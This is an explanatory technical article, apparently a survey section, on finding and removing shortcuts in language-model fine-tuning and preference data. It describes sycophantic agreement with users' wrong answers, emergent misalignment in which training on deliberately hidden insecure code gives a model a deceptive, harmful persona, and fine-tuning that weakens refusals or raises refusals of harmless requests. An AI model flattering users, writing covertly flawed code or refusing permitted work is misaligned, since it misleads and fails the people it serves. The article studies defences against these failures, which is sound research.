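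### What a high loss can mean

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The loss of an answer $y$ with $T$ tokens is usually the average

$$\ell(x,y) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before $y_t$. Suppose a reference model has learned to agree with users and gives the first word of a correction a probability of 5 per cent. That token has a loss of 3.0, compared with 0.05 for an agreement that the model expects with 95 per cent probability. Once the correction has begun, the model may predict the rest of it about as well as any other text. In a 200-token answer, the difference of 2.9 then raises the average loss by only 0.015, and an unusual name or a clumsy sentence can easily raise it more. Adding up the losses instead of averaging them keeps the full difference but makes long answers look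 like errors. If a typical token has a loss of 1, three extra tokens outweigh the correction.

Even an unusually high loss is ambiguous. A model's loss may be equally high on a correction of a user's false claim, the melting point of an obscure compound, and a wrong date. Giving all three extra weight would weaken the shortcut, but it would also teach the model the wrong date.

To get a yes-or-no error again, we can have the reference model answer each prompt and ask a judge whether its answer agrees in substance with the demonstration. A model that always agrees with users would fail on prompts where the user states a false opinion, regardless of answer length. But the judge may rely on the same shortcut, and a request for a poem has no single correct answer to compare against.

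### Weighting groups of tokens

If only a few tokens in an answer matter, training can give those tokens more weight. Heimann and Jacob (2026), in *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains*, do this to teach models facts. Their loss averages over the $n_c$ tokens in each group $c$ and then over the $K$ groups:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{c}\frac{1}{n_c}\sum_{t\in c}\ell_t$$

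One dataset, Housing-QA, contains 1,176 yes-or-no questions about housing law in particular US states. Each demonstration gives the answer, a citation and a few words of standard prose. The answer makes up 5 per cent of the tokens and the citation 81 per cent, so ordinary fine-tuning mostly teaches the model to produce citations. Balancing raises the answer's share of the weight to a third.

Heimann and Jacob measured how well a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model separated states where the answer is yes from those where it is no. The AUROC was 0.56 before fine-tuning, 0.65 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.76 after balanced fine-tuning. Part of the 0.11 advantage of balanced fine-tuning comes from its larger training steps. When they lowered its learning rate so that the first step was about as large as in ordinary fine-tuning, the advantage shrank to 0.03. It was 0.09 when each method used its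 own best learning rate.

These groups divide tokens by their role within an answer, so they don't separate examples that fit a shortcut from counterexamples to it. Balancing the groups would give more weight to the word that corrects a user, but also to the word that agrees with one. To remove a shortcut, a developer would have to divide the answer tokens again by whether the shortcut predicts them.

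The same experiments suggest that loss alone is a poor guide to which tokens matter. Grouping tokens by their loss under the original model did no better than grouping them at random. Rho-1, a method that selects tokens whose loss is high compared with that of a model trained on curated data, reached only 0.60 with Qwen, though it beat ordinary fine-tuning with Llama 3.1 8B, 0.68 to 0.63. SFT-GO, which applies a form of group DRO to tokens, reached 0.63 with its own groups, based on word statistics, and 0.76 with the role-based groups. Good groups evidently mattered more than the choice between balancing and group DRO.

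Heimann and Jacob also had a language model, Claude Opus 5, mark the groups. On Housing-QA this kept most of the benefit (the paper gives both 85 and 98.8 per cent), because citations are easy to recognize. The benefit disappeared on NC-REAL, a dataset of real statutes with altered values, such as a notice period of 37 days, which a model cannot know from pretraining. Ordinary fine-tuning made Qwen prefer the new value to the real one in 90.9 per cent of cases, compared with 95.4 per cent after balancing with the correct groups and 90.5 per cent with Claude's groups.

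Claude's error rate on NC-REAL was 29.3 per cent. Random errors at about the same rate hardly reduced the benefit, so Heimann and Jacob blame the kind of error rather than the rate. A statute may contain several numbers, and marking a plausible but wrong one puts the extra weight on the wrong fact. A language model that marks flattery or corrections in demonstrations could make similarly plausible mistakes, and its overall error rate would not reveal them.

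Balancing also reduced the extent to which fine-tuning weakened refusals of harmful requests. A small Qwen model refused 95.5 per cent of these requests before fine-tuning on school mathematics, and 81.0 per cent afterwards. Giving the final answers as much total weight as the reasoning raised the rate after fine-tuning to 85.7 per cent, with almost the same accuracy in mathematics. Refusals of harmless requests also rose, from 7.3 to 10.2 per cent. Token weighting can therefore affect behaviour that is absent from the demonstrations.

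### Planted patterns in demonstrations and preference pairs

Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, tested whether supervised fine-tuning is more or less vulnerable to shortcuts than preference training. They planted patterns in either 10 or 90 per cent of the training data, then trained Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters using supervised fine-tuning, DPO or KTO (which learns from single responses marked as good or bad). Across nine datasets, this produced 162 models.

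Some patterns were irrelevant features of the correct answer, such as a date. Others made the data unnaturally narrow. For example, all answers to mathematics problems had to be between 1 and 5, so one problem about baseball cards ends with an instruction to divide the result by 20.

| Task | Example of a planted pattern | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about a document | Correct answers contain a date | Supervised fine-tuning was often about 40–48% accurate, DPO and KTO about 30–34% |
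| School mathematics | Correct solutions contain "the", "number" or "in" | DPO and KTO did better at both 10% and 90% |
| Writing under constraints | Every sentence ends with a special word | Accuracy was very low with every method |

In mathematics, accuracy often stayed the same or rose slightly as contamination increased from 10 to 90 per cent. Accuracy dropped most clearly on document questions where the preferred response was always "no answer". Supervised fine-tuning had the highest accuracy on most document questions, but Shuieh and colleagues report that its accuracy there also fell more sharply as contamination increased.

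These results don't show which method relies least on shortcuts. Shuieh and colleagues didn't train any models on clean data, and they measured accuracy on the task rather than how often a model used the planted pattern. DPO was already ahead in mathematics at 10 per cent contamination, so it may suit that task better.

The methods also had different evidence about the irrelevant features. Supervised fine-tuning uses only the chosen responses, some of which are correct without the feature. DPO also uses the rejected responses, which never contain the feature. Each pair therefore either favours the feature or is neutral, so DPO gets no counterexamples at either level. By the measure that Curci and colleagues use for preference data, the feature predicts the chosen response with 55 per cent accuracy in the 10 per cent condition and 95 per cent accuracy in the higher one.

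### Demonstrations in which the shortcut never fails

In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) fine-tuned models to rate the sentiment of restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. They deliberately removed counterexamples from the training data, so that every positive review mentioned the restaurant's ambiance and no negative review did. Because the correlation was perfect, no split of the data could separate the shortcut (ambiance) from the intended feature (sentiment).

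The test used 4,279 reviews that broke this pattern. On average, the fine-tuned models followed the shortcut in 40.3 per cent of cases. Their fine-tuning data contained no counterexamples, but pretraining had probably taught them to recognize praise and complaints. A pretrained model can therefore sometimes avoid a shortcut that its fine-tuning data cannot reveal.

Africa and Mani then tried consistency training, which rewards a model for giving consistent answers across different samples or versions of a prompt. In most of the seven methods they tested, the model answers new prompts, then trains on a selection or revision of those answers. In models of 7 to 20 billion parameters, these methods weakened the ambiance shortcut in 46 per cent of runs, about as often as expected by chance. A model that follows the shortcut will also follow it in many of the answers it trains on, so consistency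 is not evidence of what the trainers intended.

With 70-billion-parameter models, the shortcut weakened in nine of ten runs, by 25.5 points on average. This is a large effect, but each combination of method and model had only one run. Larger models may read the reviews better and so give themselves better labels, though Africa and Mani did not test this explanation.

A second dataset resembles the earlier example in which the assistant agrees about Australia's capital. In about 20 demonstrations, a user proposes the greatest common divisor of two numbers, always correctly, and the assistant confirms it. These demonstrations fit "agree with the user" and "check the arithmetic" equally well. When users later proposed wrong answers, the fine-tuned models agreed in 77.6 per cent of cases on average.

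Consistency training reduced this sycophancy in only 43 of 174 runs. Training the model on a single unselected answer to each prompt had almost no effect on average, so Africa and Mani attribute part of the increase to how the other methods select or revise answers. The increase was about 20 points for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B but close to zero for the instruction-tuned version.

### Emergent misalignment from insecure code

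Every demonstration can also contain an unwanted trait that is not a visible feature such as a word or an agreement. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model to write code with hidden security flaws and found that it also gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, such as those about ethics or personal advice, an effect called emergent misalignment.

Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, explain it by the way the data came about. GPT-4o wrote the code under instructions to hide the flaws, as a malicious programmer would. Every example therefore carries both a task, writing insecure code, and a persona, someone who wants to deceive. They describe a model's answers as a mixture over personas $p$:

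$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_p P(y \mid x, p)\,P(p \mid x)$$

Before fine-tuning, the persona a model is likely to adopt depends on the prompt. For example, a question from a child makes a teacher persona more likely. Fine-tuning on code from a malicious programmer makes the malicious persona more likely for every prompt, even prompts unrelated to code.

A control experiment by Betley and colleagues supports this explanation. When they kept the same insecure code but gave it an educational framing, the broad misalignment did not appear. Insecure code is therefore not enough to cause the effect, and what the context implies about why it was written also matters.

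The control dataset contains the same code as the original, so a search through the answers could not separate the harmful demonstrations from the harmless ones. Every example in the original dataset has the malicious framing, so that dataset has no second environment. A dataset that mixed both framings might supply one, but a developer would have to know that the framing mattered.

### GRASP

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues look for the trait in the model's weights instead of the data. Their method, GRASP, uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common way to fine-tune large models cheaply. LoRA leaves each original weight matrix unchanged and learns a correction $\Delta W$ made from a small number of directions. This correction is roughly proportional to the sum of the gradients $g_i$ from the $N$ training examples. GRASP treats each gradient as the sum of a part that teaches the trait and a part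 that teaches the task, $g_i = g_i^S + g_i^T$, and makes three assumptions about them:

1. **The trait is coherent.** Every example pushes the weights in the same direction, though with different strength: $g_i^S = \alpha_i u_S v_S^\top$, with $\alpha_i > 0$ and an average of $\bar\alpha_S$. The vector $v_S$ describes which inputs trigger the trait, and $u_S$ describes its effect on the output.
2. **The task is complex.** The average task gradient $\mu_T$ spreads about evenly over $r_T$ directions, because insecure code includes many kinds of flaw. What remains in each example is noise of size $\tau$, which tends to cancel out over many examples.
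3. **The trait is surprising.** The pretrained model does not expect it to accompany the task, so it produces a much larger gradient: $\bar\alpha_S \gg \|\mu_T\|_F$ and $\bar\alpha_S \gg \tau/\sqrt{N}$. Here $\|\cdot\|_F$ measures the overall size of a matrix.

If these assumptions hold, the trait is the strongest single component of $\Delta W$. The top singular vectors of a matrix, $u_1$ and $v_1$, are the output and input directions of its strongest component. Let $m = |u_1 \cdot u_S|\,|v_1 \cdot v_S|$ measure how well they match the trait's own directions, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (exactly). Gilligan-Lee and colleagues prove that

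$$m \ge 1 - \frac{2}{\sqrt{r_T}}\cdot\frac{\|\mu_T\|_F}{\bar\alpha_S} - \varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is an error from noise that shrinks as the number of examples grows. If the trait's gradient is five times as large as the task's and the task has 16 directions, the guarantee is 0.9, ignoring noise. If the two are equally large and the task has four directions, the guarantee is 0, so the theorem says nothing.

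GRASP first fine-tunes the model in the ordinary way and computes $u_1$ and $v_1$ for every adapted weight matrix. It then discards this fine-tune and starts again from the original model. During the second fine-tune, it removes the suspected component from each gradient $g$:

$$g \leftarrow g - \langle g,\, u_1 v_1^\top\rangle\, u_1 v_1^\top$$

For example, if $u_1$ and $v_1$ both point along the first axis of a two-by-two matrix, the gradient $\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}$ becomes $\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}$. GRASP prevents fine-tuning from adding to the weights along this direction but keeps what the original weights already contained there. Many earlier methods instead delete a direction from the model's activations, which may also remove useful knowledge.

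The optimizer rescales gradients after the projection, which could reintroduce the trait. On the medical data described below, the suspected direction's share of the final update fell from 0.72 to 0.015 on average, so the rescaling restored little of that direction.

#### Results on insecure code

The first test used a 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model and 6,000 examples of insecure code. The table shows, in percentages, how often the model gave misaligned answers to general questions and how often it wrote vulnerable code when the task called for it. The first count of misaligned answers excludes incoherent ones.

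| Method | Needs labels for the trait | Misaligned (coherent answers) | Misaligned (broader count) | Vulnerable code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | – | 4.0 | 59.1 | 93.9 |
| CAFT-PCA | yes | 0.5 | – | 84.8 |
| Gradient projection, labelled direction, 1 epoch | yes | 0.6 | 1.0 | 78.8 |
| Gradient projection, labelled direction, 2 epochs | yes | 3.3 | 9.8 | 93.6 |
| GRASP, 2 epochs | no | 0.0 | 0.0 | 86.2 |
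| GRASP, 3 epochs | no | 0.0 | 0.0 | 92.3 |

CAFT-PCA blocks selected directions in the model's activations during training. The labelled direction comes from comparing the model's activations on misaligned and aligned answers. Misalignment returned when training with that direction continued for a second epoch, but it did not return with GRASP after three epochs.

This is GRASP's strongest result. The evaluation found none in 800 answers, but the true rate could still be as high as about 0.4 per cent. GRASP also needed longer training to learn the task. After two epochs, about as long as the ordinary fine-tune, it was nearly 8 points behind on vulnerable code.

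#### Results on medical advice and political drift

The second test used 7,049 conversations in which an assistant gives subtly wrong medical advice. With a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, GRASP reduced coherent misaligned answers to general questions from 2.7 to 0.5 per cent, or from roughly 20 answers to 4. Because these counts are small, the fivefold reduction is uncertain. On medical questions, the model followed the instructions behind the training data as closely as it did after ordinary fine-tuning, scoring 2.28 out of 5. Blocking the same direction in the model's activity during training left more misalignment (1.3 per cent) but raised this score to 2.85.

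The medical data are also an awkward test, because giving subtly wrong advice is both the task and an example of the unwanted trait. Success means that the model behaves badly only on medical questions.

For the third test, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues used financial discussions from Reddit, of which 70 per cent leaned politically right and 30 per cent were neutral. They scored the model's statements on other political topics from 0 (left) to 1 (right). The average was 0.336 before fine-tuning, 0.473 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.397 with GRASP, so GRASP prevented just over half of the rightward drift.

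The model fine-tuned with GRASP also scored higher than the one fine-tuned the ordinary way on the substance of its financial advice, at 0.99 against 0.77 out of 5, but both scored lower than the original model's 1.69.

The Reddit data, unlike the insecure code, could be split because GPT-4o had already labelled each document's political lean, and almost a third of the training documents were neutral. A developer with these labels could train on the neutral documents alone or give them more weight. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues did not compare GRASP with either option, so it is unclear whether GRASP does better than a simple split when one is available.

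### Whether the unwanted trait dominates the update

GRASP removes the trait only if the trait is the strongest component of the update. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues report that one component stood out in all three tests, but they give figures only for the medical and political data. On the medical data, the top component accounted for 60.2 per cent of the update's variance and was 2.3 times as strong as the second. On the political data, the figures were 63.4 per cent and 2.8 times.

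These figures don't fit the third assumption well. If the top component contains 60 per cent of the variance, the others combined are about 0.8 times as large. Some of that is noise, but the assumption requires the trait to be much larger than the whole task. An appendix uses a weaker condition, which only requires the trait to be much stronger than any single task direction. A ratio of 2.3 is closer to satisfying that.

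The ratio also limits the theorem's guarantee. When the top component is $r$ times as strong as the second, the proof implies a guarantee of at most $(r-1)/(r+1)$. This is 0.39 for the average medical ratio and 0.75 for the highest reported ratio, 7. The method may find the trait more accurately than the theorem guarantees.

A dominant component also doesn't have to be the trait. The medical answers share a friendly, confident tone, and the Reddit posts share a casual style. Either could produce a strong, coherent update. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues themselves suggest that GRASP's financial advice was more substantial partly because the model had picked up less of Reddit's casual style.

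For insecure code, the evidence is indirect. Removing the top component eliminated the misalignment and preserved most of the task performance, which is consistent with that component being the malicious persona. However, a model can learn a complex task through the remaining directions, so good performance after retraining does not prove that the removed component was unrelated to the task. The slower learning with GRASP may indicate that the component was related to the task.

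A more direct test would compare the updates from the malicious and educational versions of the same code. If surprise makes the trait dominant, the top component should stand out less in the educational version. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues cite the educational-code experiment in support of their assumption, but the absence of misalignment doesn't show how strong the update's components were. Another useful test would remove the second component, or a random one, and check whether the misalignment remains.

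GRASP faces a version of the impossibility result for pooled data. Suppose a company fine-tunes a model to answer varied legal questions in plain language. Plain language is the coherent feature that every demonstration shares. If it is also the feature that the pretrained model least expects, GRASP would remove the behaviour the company wants, just as EIIL discards colour when colour is the intended feature. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues recommend inspecting the top component before deciding whether to remove it. The company could do this by adding only that component to the original model and reading how its answers change.

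## Checking a discovered split

Every search method described so far returns a split, even when the data contain no shortcut. The examples it sets apart may be counterexamples, mislabelled, hard to judge or close to a random selection, and a model's errors alone can't show which. Pezeshki and colleagues note that CrossSplit, a method for training on noisy labels, resembles XRM in having two networks predict examples they did not train on. CrossSplit treats a confident mistake as a sign of a wrong label, but XRM treats it as a sign of a shortcut.

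Five checks help to separate these cases. It makes sense to run them in order of cost, since a split that fails a cheap check rarely justifies retraining a model. The table shows what a developer should expect to see in each case:

| Check | Shortcut | Wrong labels | Difficult examples | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare with random splits | some feature differs clearly | differs only if mistakes follow a feature | topic or length often differs | no clear difference |
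| Repeat the search | high overlap | high overlap | overlap shrinks with better models | overlap near chance |
| Read a sample | labels right, feature misleading | labels wrong | readers hesitate or disagree | looks like the full dataset |
| Edit the feature | predictions move | little change | little change | little change |
| Retrain, test on reversed data | accuracy rises | no gain, or a loss | little change | no change |

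Splits found in practice often mix real counterexamples with wrong labels. In the earlier example of 1,000 preference pairs with 10 per cent wrong labels, the better response is longer in 950 pairs. A reference model that always prefers the longer response makes 140 errors, of which 45 are real counterexamples and 95 are pairs with wrong labels.

### Random splits and repeated runs

The comparison with random splits should use a property that wasn't used to create the split. An error set always has a higher loss than a random set, so a difference in loss is not evidence that the split is meaningful. Response length is more informative if the developer doesn't yet know what the reference model relies on. In the example, the preferred response was the shorter one in all 140 pairs of the error set. A random set of 140 would contain about 20 such pairs, and 95 per cent of random sets would contain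 between 12 and 27.

If a developer compares 50 features across a split, some will look unusual by chance. One remedy is to put the differences on a common scale and record the largest one in each of 1,000 random splits. A feature of the real split counts as unusual only if its difference exceeds nearly all of those 1,000 values.

The next check is to repeat the search with other random seeds. Two random sets of 140 pairs from 1,000 share about 20 pairs, so if two runs share 110, the result is stable. The shared pairs could still be wrong labels, because any competent model's predictions will conflict with the same mislabelled pairs. Two runs may also pick different examples of the same shortcut, so low overlap does not always mean the search has failed. Developers should therefore also compare which features stand out in each run.

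Changing the model is a stricter test, but the result is harder to interpret. In *UNMASK*, the three patterns that only BERT relied on were the same for all three seeds. A split that disappears with a different model may therefore reflect a shortcut that only the first model uses. The search was fairly stable. Eight of the final ten patterns were the same when an open model, gpt-oss-120b, replaced GPT-4o in proposing patterns. The rerun cost about three dollars.

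### Reading a sample by hand

For the hand check, a developer can mix 50 pairs from the error set with 50 from the full dataset. Readers should not know which set a pair came from or which response the original rater chose. They decide which response is better and note when the choice is close. In the example, the error-set sample should contain 50 × 45/140 ≈ 16 real counterexamples, and the other sample 50 × 45/1,000 ≈ 2. The full expected counts are:

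| | 50 pairs from the error set | 50 pairs from all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Real counterexamples | 16 | 2 |
| Wrong labels | 34 | 5 |
| Correctly labelled agreeing examples | 0 | 43 |

At this sample size, chance is unlikely to hide the difference between the two samples. About 95 per cent of the time, the first would contain between 11 and 21 counterexamples and the second no more than 5.

Wrong labels and counterexamples are both about seven times as common in the error set as in the full dataset. Finding many odd pairs is therefore not enough to show that the split has picked out counterexamples, and readers also have to judge whether each label is right. If the reference model had learned to recognize the better response instead of the longer one, all 100 of its errors would be pairs with wrong labels, and none would be counterexamples.

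*Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (Min, Lee et al., 2025) reports a similar comparison on Anthropic's helpfulness data. Its method ranks preference pairs by how much they harm a reward model's judgement of concise answers. People judged the 100 highest-ranked pairs and 100 random ones, and found 47 wrong labels in the first set and 13 in the second. The number of ties was similar (15 and 18). The ranking had mostly picked up wrong labels rather than close calls, so it would make sense to correct those labels instead of giving the pairs more weight.

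Looking at the examples in each group can also suggest what the shortcut is. Pezeshki and colleagues ran XRM on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs with no marked environments. The planes it classified correctly were mostly in blue skies and the deer mostly in green landscapes, which suggests that the background was a shortcut. But the misclassified images were also less typical, so they may just have been harder to classify.

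People can easily trust such impressions too much. In the study by Johnson and colleagues, participants found the photographs selected by an algorithm easier to describe than randomly chosen errors, but many of their descriptions were still wrong.

### Editing the suspected feature

An edit tests whether the model relies on the feature the readers noticed. For length, a developer could shorten the longer response without removing content and see whether its reward falls. A second edit should change about as many words without changing the length. If both edits lower the reward equally, the model may be reacting to the rewriting rather than the length.

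Changing only one feature is hard. When several suspected patterns occurred in the same text, *UNMASK* usually removed them together, so its effect sizes can overstate what each pattern contributes. Removing interjections along with other patterns lowered BERT's predicted probability of toxicity by 24 points, but interjections failed the test when removed alone.

Skipping this check can waste a retraining run or make the model worse. *UNMASK* retrained the last layer of a film-review classifier using eight sentiment-word patterns that had failed the edit test. Accuracy barely changed on film reviews (92.1 to 91.9 per cent) and fell from 79.0 to 75.3 per cent on tweets. The result comes from a single run, but it is consistent with sentiment words being part of the task.

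### Retraining and testing on reversed data

The check that takes the most compute is to retrain on the split and test the new model where the correlation is reversed. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) shows how to set up such a test, although it studies a different remedy, telling the model during training to use the shortcut. It fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on restaurant reviews with the ambiance shortcut described earlier, then measured accuracy on reviews with the opposite pattern. A control model trained on data without the correlation showed how much the shortcut had reduced accuracy.

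As another control, a developer should retrain a model in the same way on a random split of the same size. Any gain this model shares comes from the retraining method, not the discovered split. The test data should also include examples where the shortcut and the intended goal give the same answer, to catch a model that has only learned to do the opposite of the shortcut.

Once developers can name the feature, they can easily collect reversed data. Africa and Mani simply filtered existing reviews to get 4,038 agreeing examples for training and even more counterexamples for testing. Most preference datasets would contain far fewer counterexamples, so developers would have to write new pairs.

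### Calibrating a method with a planted shortcut

A negative result is hard to interpret unless the developer knows what the method is able to find. Planting a shortcut provides that information. If $C$ is the set of planted counterexamples and $S$ is the set that the method returns, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{|S \cap C|}{|S|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|S \cap C|}{|C|}$$

In the running example, precision is 45/140, or 32 per cent, and recall is 100 per cent. A random set of 140 pairs would have a precision of 4.5 per cent and a recall of 14 per cent. The calibration has four steps:

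1. Choose a feature that a program can detect, such as a stock phrase. Add it to the chosen response in many pairs and to the rejected response in a few, and keep a record of which pairs are counterexamples.
2. Vary the strength of the shortcut and the number of counterexamples separately. With 1,900 agreeing pairs and 100 counterexamples, the phrase is right 95 per cent of the time. With 190 and 10 it is equally reliable, but there are far fewer counterexamples to find.
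3. Run the method several times with the settings intended for the real data, and include a realistic share of wrong labels.
4. Reduce the number of counterexamples until the method does no better than a random set, or until precision is too low to be useful.

How much precision is needed depends on the next step. If someone reads a sample of 50 pairs, precision must be about 6 per cent or higher for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one counterexample. With 10 per cent wrong labels, precision falls below that level when the better response is shorter in fewer than about 7 of every 1,000 pairs, even if the reference model uses only length. The method still recovers every counterexample at that point, but a reader might see only wrong labels in the sample.

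If a method fails, either the reference model did not learn the shortcut or the search did not find it. Eyuboglu and colleagues told these causes apart by also testing Domino on synthetic models, whose predictions are drawn at random with chosen error rates inside and outside the planted slice. They measured the strength of a planted correlation by its correlation coefficient, which is 0.9 when two labels are equally common and a feature matches them 95 per cent of the time.

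A planted shortcut may also be easier to find than a natural one. In the ambiance experiment, *Inoculation Prompting* tagged each prompt with the concepts in the review, which made the correlation easier to learn. It did not use these tags in a second experiment, where the shortcut was food. A method that can find a tag or a stock phrase may still miss flattery, so the calibration should include at least one subtle feature.

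### Published recovery rates

*Just Train Twice* reports precision and recall for its error sets, counting only the group on which ordinary training does worst. The size of each error set follows from the other figures:

| Dataset | Worst group's share of training data | Error set's share of training data | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1.2% | about 5% | 19.1% | 87.5% |
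| CelebA | 0.9% | about 9% | 9.4% | 94.7% |
| MultiNLI | 1.0% | about 30% | 2.2% | 67.1% |
| CivilComments | 0.9% | about 11% | 7.8% | 96.9% |

Recall is hard to interpret without the size of the set, because a larger set contains more of the group by chance. On MultiNLI, the error set contained two thirds of the worst group, but a random set of the same size would have contained almost a third. Some measures leave out recall. *CB-SLICE* (2026), a method for finding and describing slices, uses Precision@10, which checks only the ten examples most likely to belong to each slice. That is enough to name a slice, but not to tell whether its other members are suitable for retraining.

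*Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation Requires Preciser Group Inference* (2024) reports better recovery with GIC. GIC trains a classifier whose predictions relate to the labels differently in the training data than in a second dataset with a different mix of groups. Its recall of the minority groups was above 60% on every dataset and above 80% on CivilComments.

These text results come from classifiers, and very few studies report recovery rates for language model fine-tuning data. Shuieh and colleagues, Ng and colleagues and *Inoculation Prompting* all planted shortcuts in such data, but they measured the trained models' accuracy, not whether a search could recover the counterexamples. Africa and Mani's reviews could fill part of this gap. If 213 of the held-out counterexamples were returned to the training set, they would make up 5 per cent of it, and 41 would make up 1 per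 cent.

Min and colleagues come closest. They took 15,000 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data and switched some labels to favour the longer response (6.56 per cent of labels) or, in a separate test, the more sycophantic one (4.17 per cent). They then trained a reward model based on Llama 3 8B and estimated the influence of each pair $d_i$ on the loss $L_{\text{val}}$ over a small set of trusted pairs:

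$$I(d_i) = -\nabla_\theta L_{\text{val}}^\top\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \ell(d_i)$$

Here $\ell(d_i)$ is the loss on the pair, and $H$ describes how the training loss curves around the trained parameters. A positive value means that giving the pair more weight would make the model worse on the trusted set. The AUROC for detecting the switched labels was 0.80 for length and 0.711 for sycophancy, compared with about 0.6 for other scoring methods.

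A detector with an AUROC of 0.711 can still have low precision when the target is rare. It might catch 60 per cent of the switched pairs while flagging 30 per cent of the others. Only about 8 per cent of the flagged pairs would then have switched labels.

The planted pairs also had wrong labels that followed the shortcut, whereas counterexamples have correct labels that contradict it. The method can only be used once a particular bias is suspected, because the trusted pairs must show the right behaviour for that bias. Fifty trusted pairs were enough, but the AUROC was only 0.620 when they came from a different dataset. The results therefore don't show how well an unsupervised search would recover counterexamples from preference data.

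### Scores that make a split look better or worse than it is

Group labels in the validation data can inflate a method's results even if the search never uses them. The GIC paper lists GIC among the methods that need no group labels, but it used such labels to decide when to stop training the final model. Without them, worst-group accuracy fell from 72.5 to 67.6 per cent on CivilComments and from 86.3 to 80.1 per cent on Waterbirds. JTT lost even more accuracy without them. A developer looking for an unknown shortcut has no such labels, so the lower figures are the relevant ones.

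A different problem is that scoring a split only against groups people have already defined can miss other shortcuts. The standard MultiNLI benchmark tests only the negation shortcut, so a model can do well on it and still rely on words that the two sentences share. *AGRO* (2022), which searches for groups with many errors, added a test for shared words for this reason. Three of the ten patterns that *UNMASK* found on CivilComments also fall outside that benchmark's identity groups: insults, interjections and frequent use of "you".

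Scoring a split against known groups can also make a good split look bad. Most of GIC's gender errors on CelebA were women with short hair, whom it grouped with men. These count as errors under the gender labels, but if the classifier relies on hair length, the inferred groups may describe its shortcut better than the labels do.

A calibration can guard against both problems if one person plants several shortcuts and another runs the search. The second person may use one shortcut to choose the settings, but should learn about the others only after submitting the split.

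## Retraining once a split is known

Once a split has passed its checks, the developer has a set of likely counterexamples and can usually name the shortcut. The counterexamples alone are enough to reweight the existing training examples. A developer who can name the shortcut can also write new examples, which is often better than reweighting when counterexamples are scarce.

### Giving counterexamples more influence

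A developer can balance the groups in three simple ways: discard agreeing pairs until the groups are the same size (subsetting), draw counterexamples more often (upsampling), or multiply the loss on counterexamples (upweighting). With 950 agreeing pairs and 50 counterexamples, subsetting leaves only 100 pairs. Upsampling keeps all 1,000 but shows the model each counterexample 19 times as often as each agreeing pair.

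Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, compared the three methods using the true groups. With upsampling and upweighting, worst-group accuracy fell sharply during training on CelebA and CivilComments. Upweighting also failed on MultiNLI, and they attribute this to too much weight on noisy examples in the small groups. Subsetting avoided these collapses, but it may be a poor choice for discovered groups, as it was for XRM's groups on CivilComments.

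Group DRO sets the weights automatically by training on whichever group currently has the highest loss. This is useful when one group is harder to learn, because equal weights may not be enough for it. It is risky when a group contains many wrong labels, because their loss stays high and the group keeps getting weight. Patterning gives every pair its own weight but needs a benchmark that already measures the bias.

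### Retraining only the last layer

An option that uses less compute is to train the whole network as usual, freeze everything except the final layer, and train a new final layer on held-out data. This assumes that the network has learned both features and that the old final layer puts too much weight on the shortcut. The original method, deep feature reweighting, uses held-out data with the same number of examples from every group.

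Earlier work had found that last-layer retraining could help even when the held-out data was as unbalanced as the training data. Hill and colleagues first suspected that this was because ordinary training squeezes all the training examples of a class into nearly the same representation, dominated by the largest group, but does not do this to unseen examples. Their measurements did not support this explanation, because the representations had not collapsed even after more than three times the usual amount of training.

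Group balance explained the results much better. Hill and colleagues varied the ratio of small to large groups from 0.05 to 1 in both the training data and the held-out data, keeping the total amount of data constant. Retraining clearly improved worst-group accuracy only when the held-out data was better balanced than the training data, and it did harm when the balance was worse. Worst-group accuracy after retraining correlated closely with that of ordinary training with the same balance, with an average correlation above 0.9 on Waterbirds and CivilComments, about 0.80 on MultiNLI, and about 0.75 on CelebA.

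So the gain from a discovered split should depend on how much it improves the balance. Suppose a held-out set has 950 agreeing pairs and 50 counterexamples, and a search flags 100 pairs, including 45 of the counterexamples. Giving the flagged and unflagged pairs equal total weight raises the counterexamples' share from 5 to 23 per cent, which is 18 of the 45 percentage points a perfect split would add. The share may not need to reach 50 per cent, since worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI fell as the groups approached equal size.

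Wrong labels are a more serious problem than stray agreeing examples. In the earlier example, where 95 of the 140 flagged pairs had wrong labels, equal weighting would give the counterexamples 16 per cent of the total weight and the wrongly labelled pairs 34 per cent. A developer who grouped the data by its recorded labels would still see the groups as equally weighted.

Last-layer retraining should suit reward models, which commonly end in a layer that turns a representation into a score. It is a less natural fit for a model trained with DPO, whose last layer predicts tokens for every kind of text. Hill and colleagues tested only classifiers.

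### How DPO puts weight on a shortcut

*Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* derives why preference training learns the shortcut, which helps explain what new examples can add. The derivation is for a simplified, "log-linear" policy, in which a response's probability is proportional to $e^{\theta^\top\phi(x,y)}$. Here $\phi$ is a fixed list of features, such as accuracy and agreement, and training changes only their weights $\theta$.

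Let $\Delta\phi$ be the chosen response's features minus the rejected one's, and $\tilde\theta$ the change in the weights since the start of training. The DPO loss is then $-\log\sigma(\beta\,\tilde\theta^\top\Delta\phi)$. If the margins $\beta\,\tilde\theta^\top\Delta\phi$ stay small, the logistic function is nearly a straight line, and training settles where

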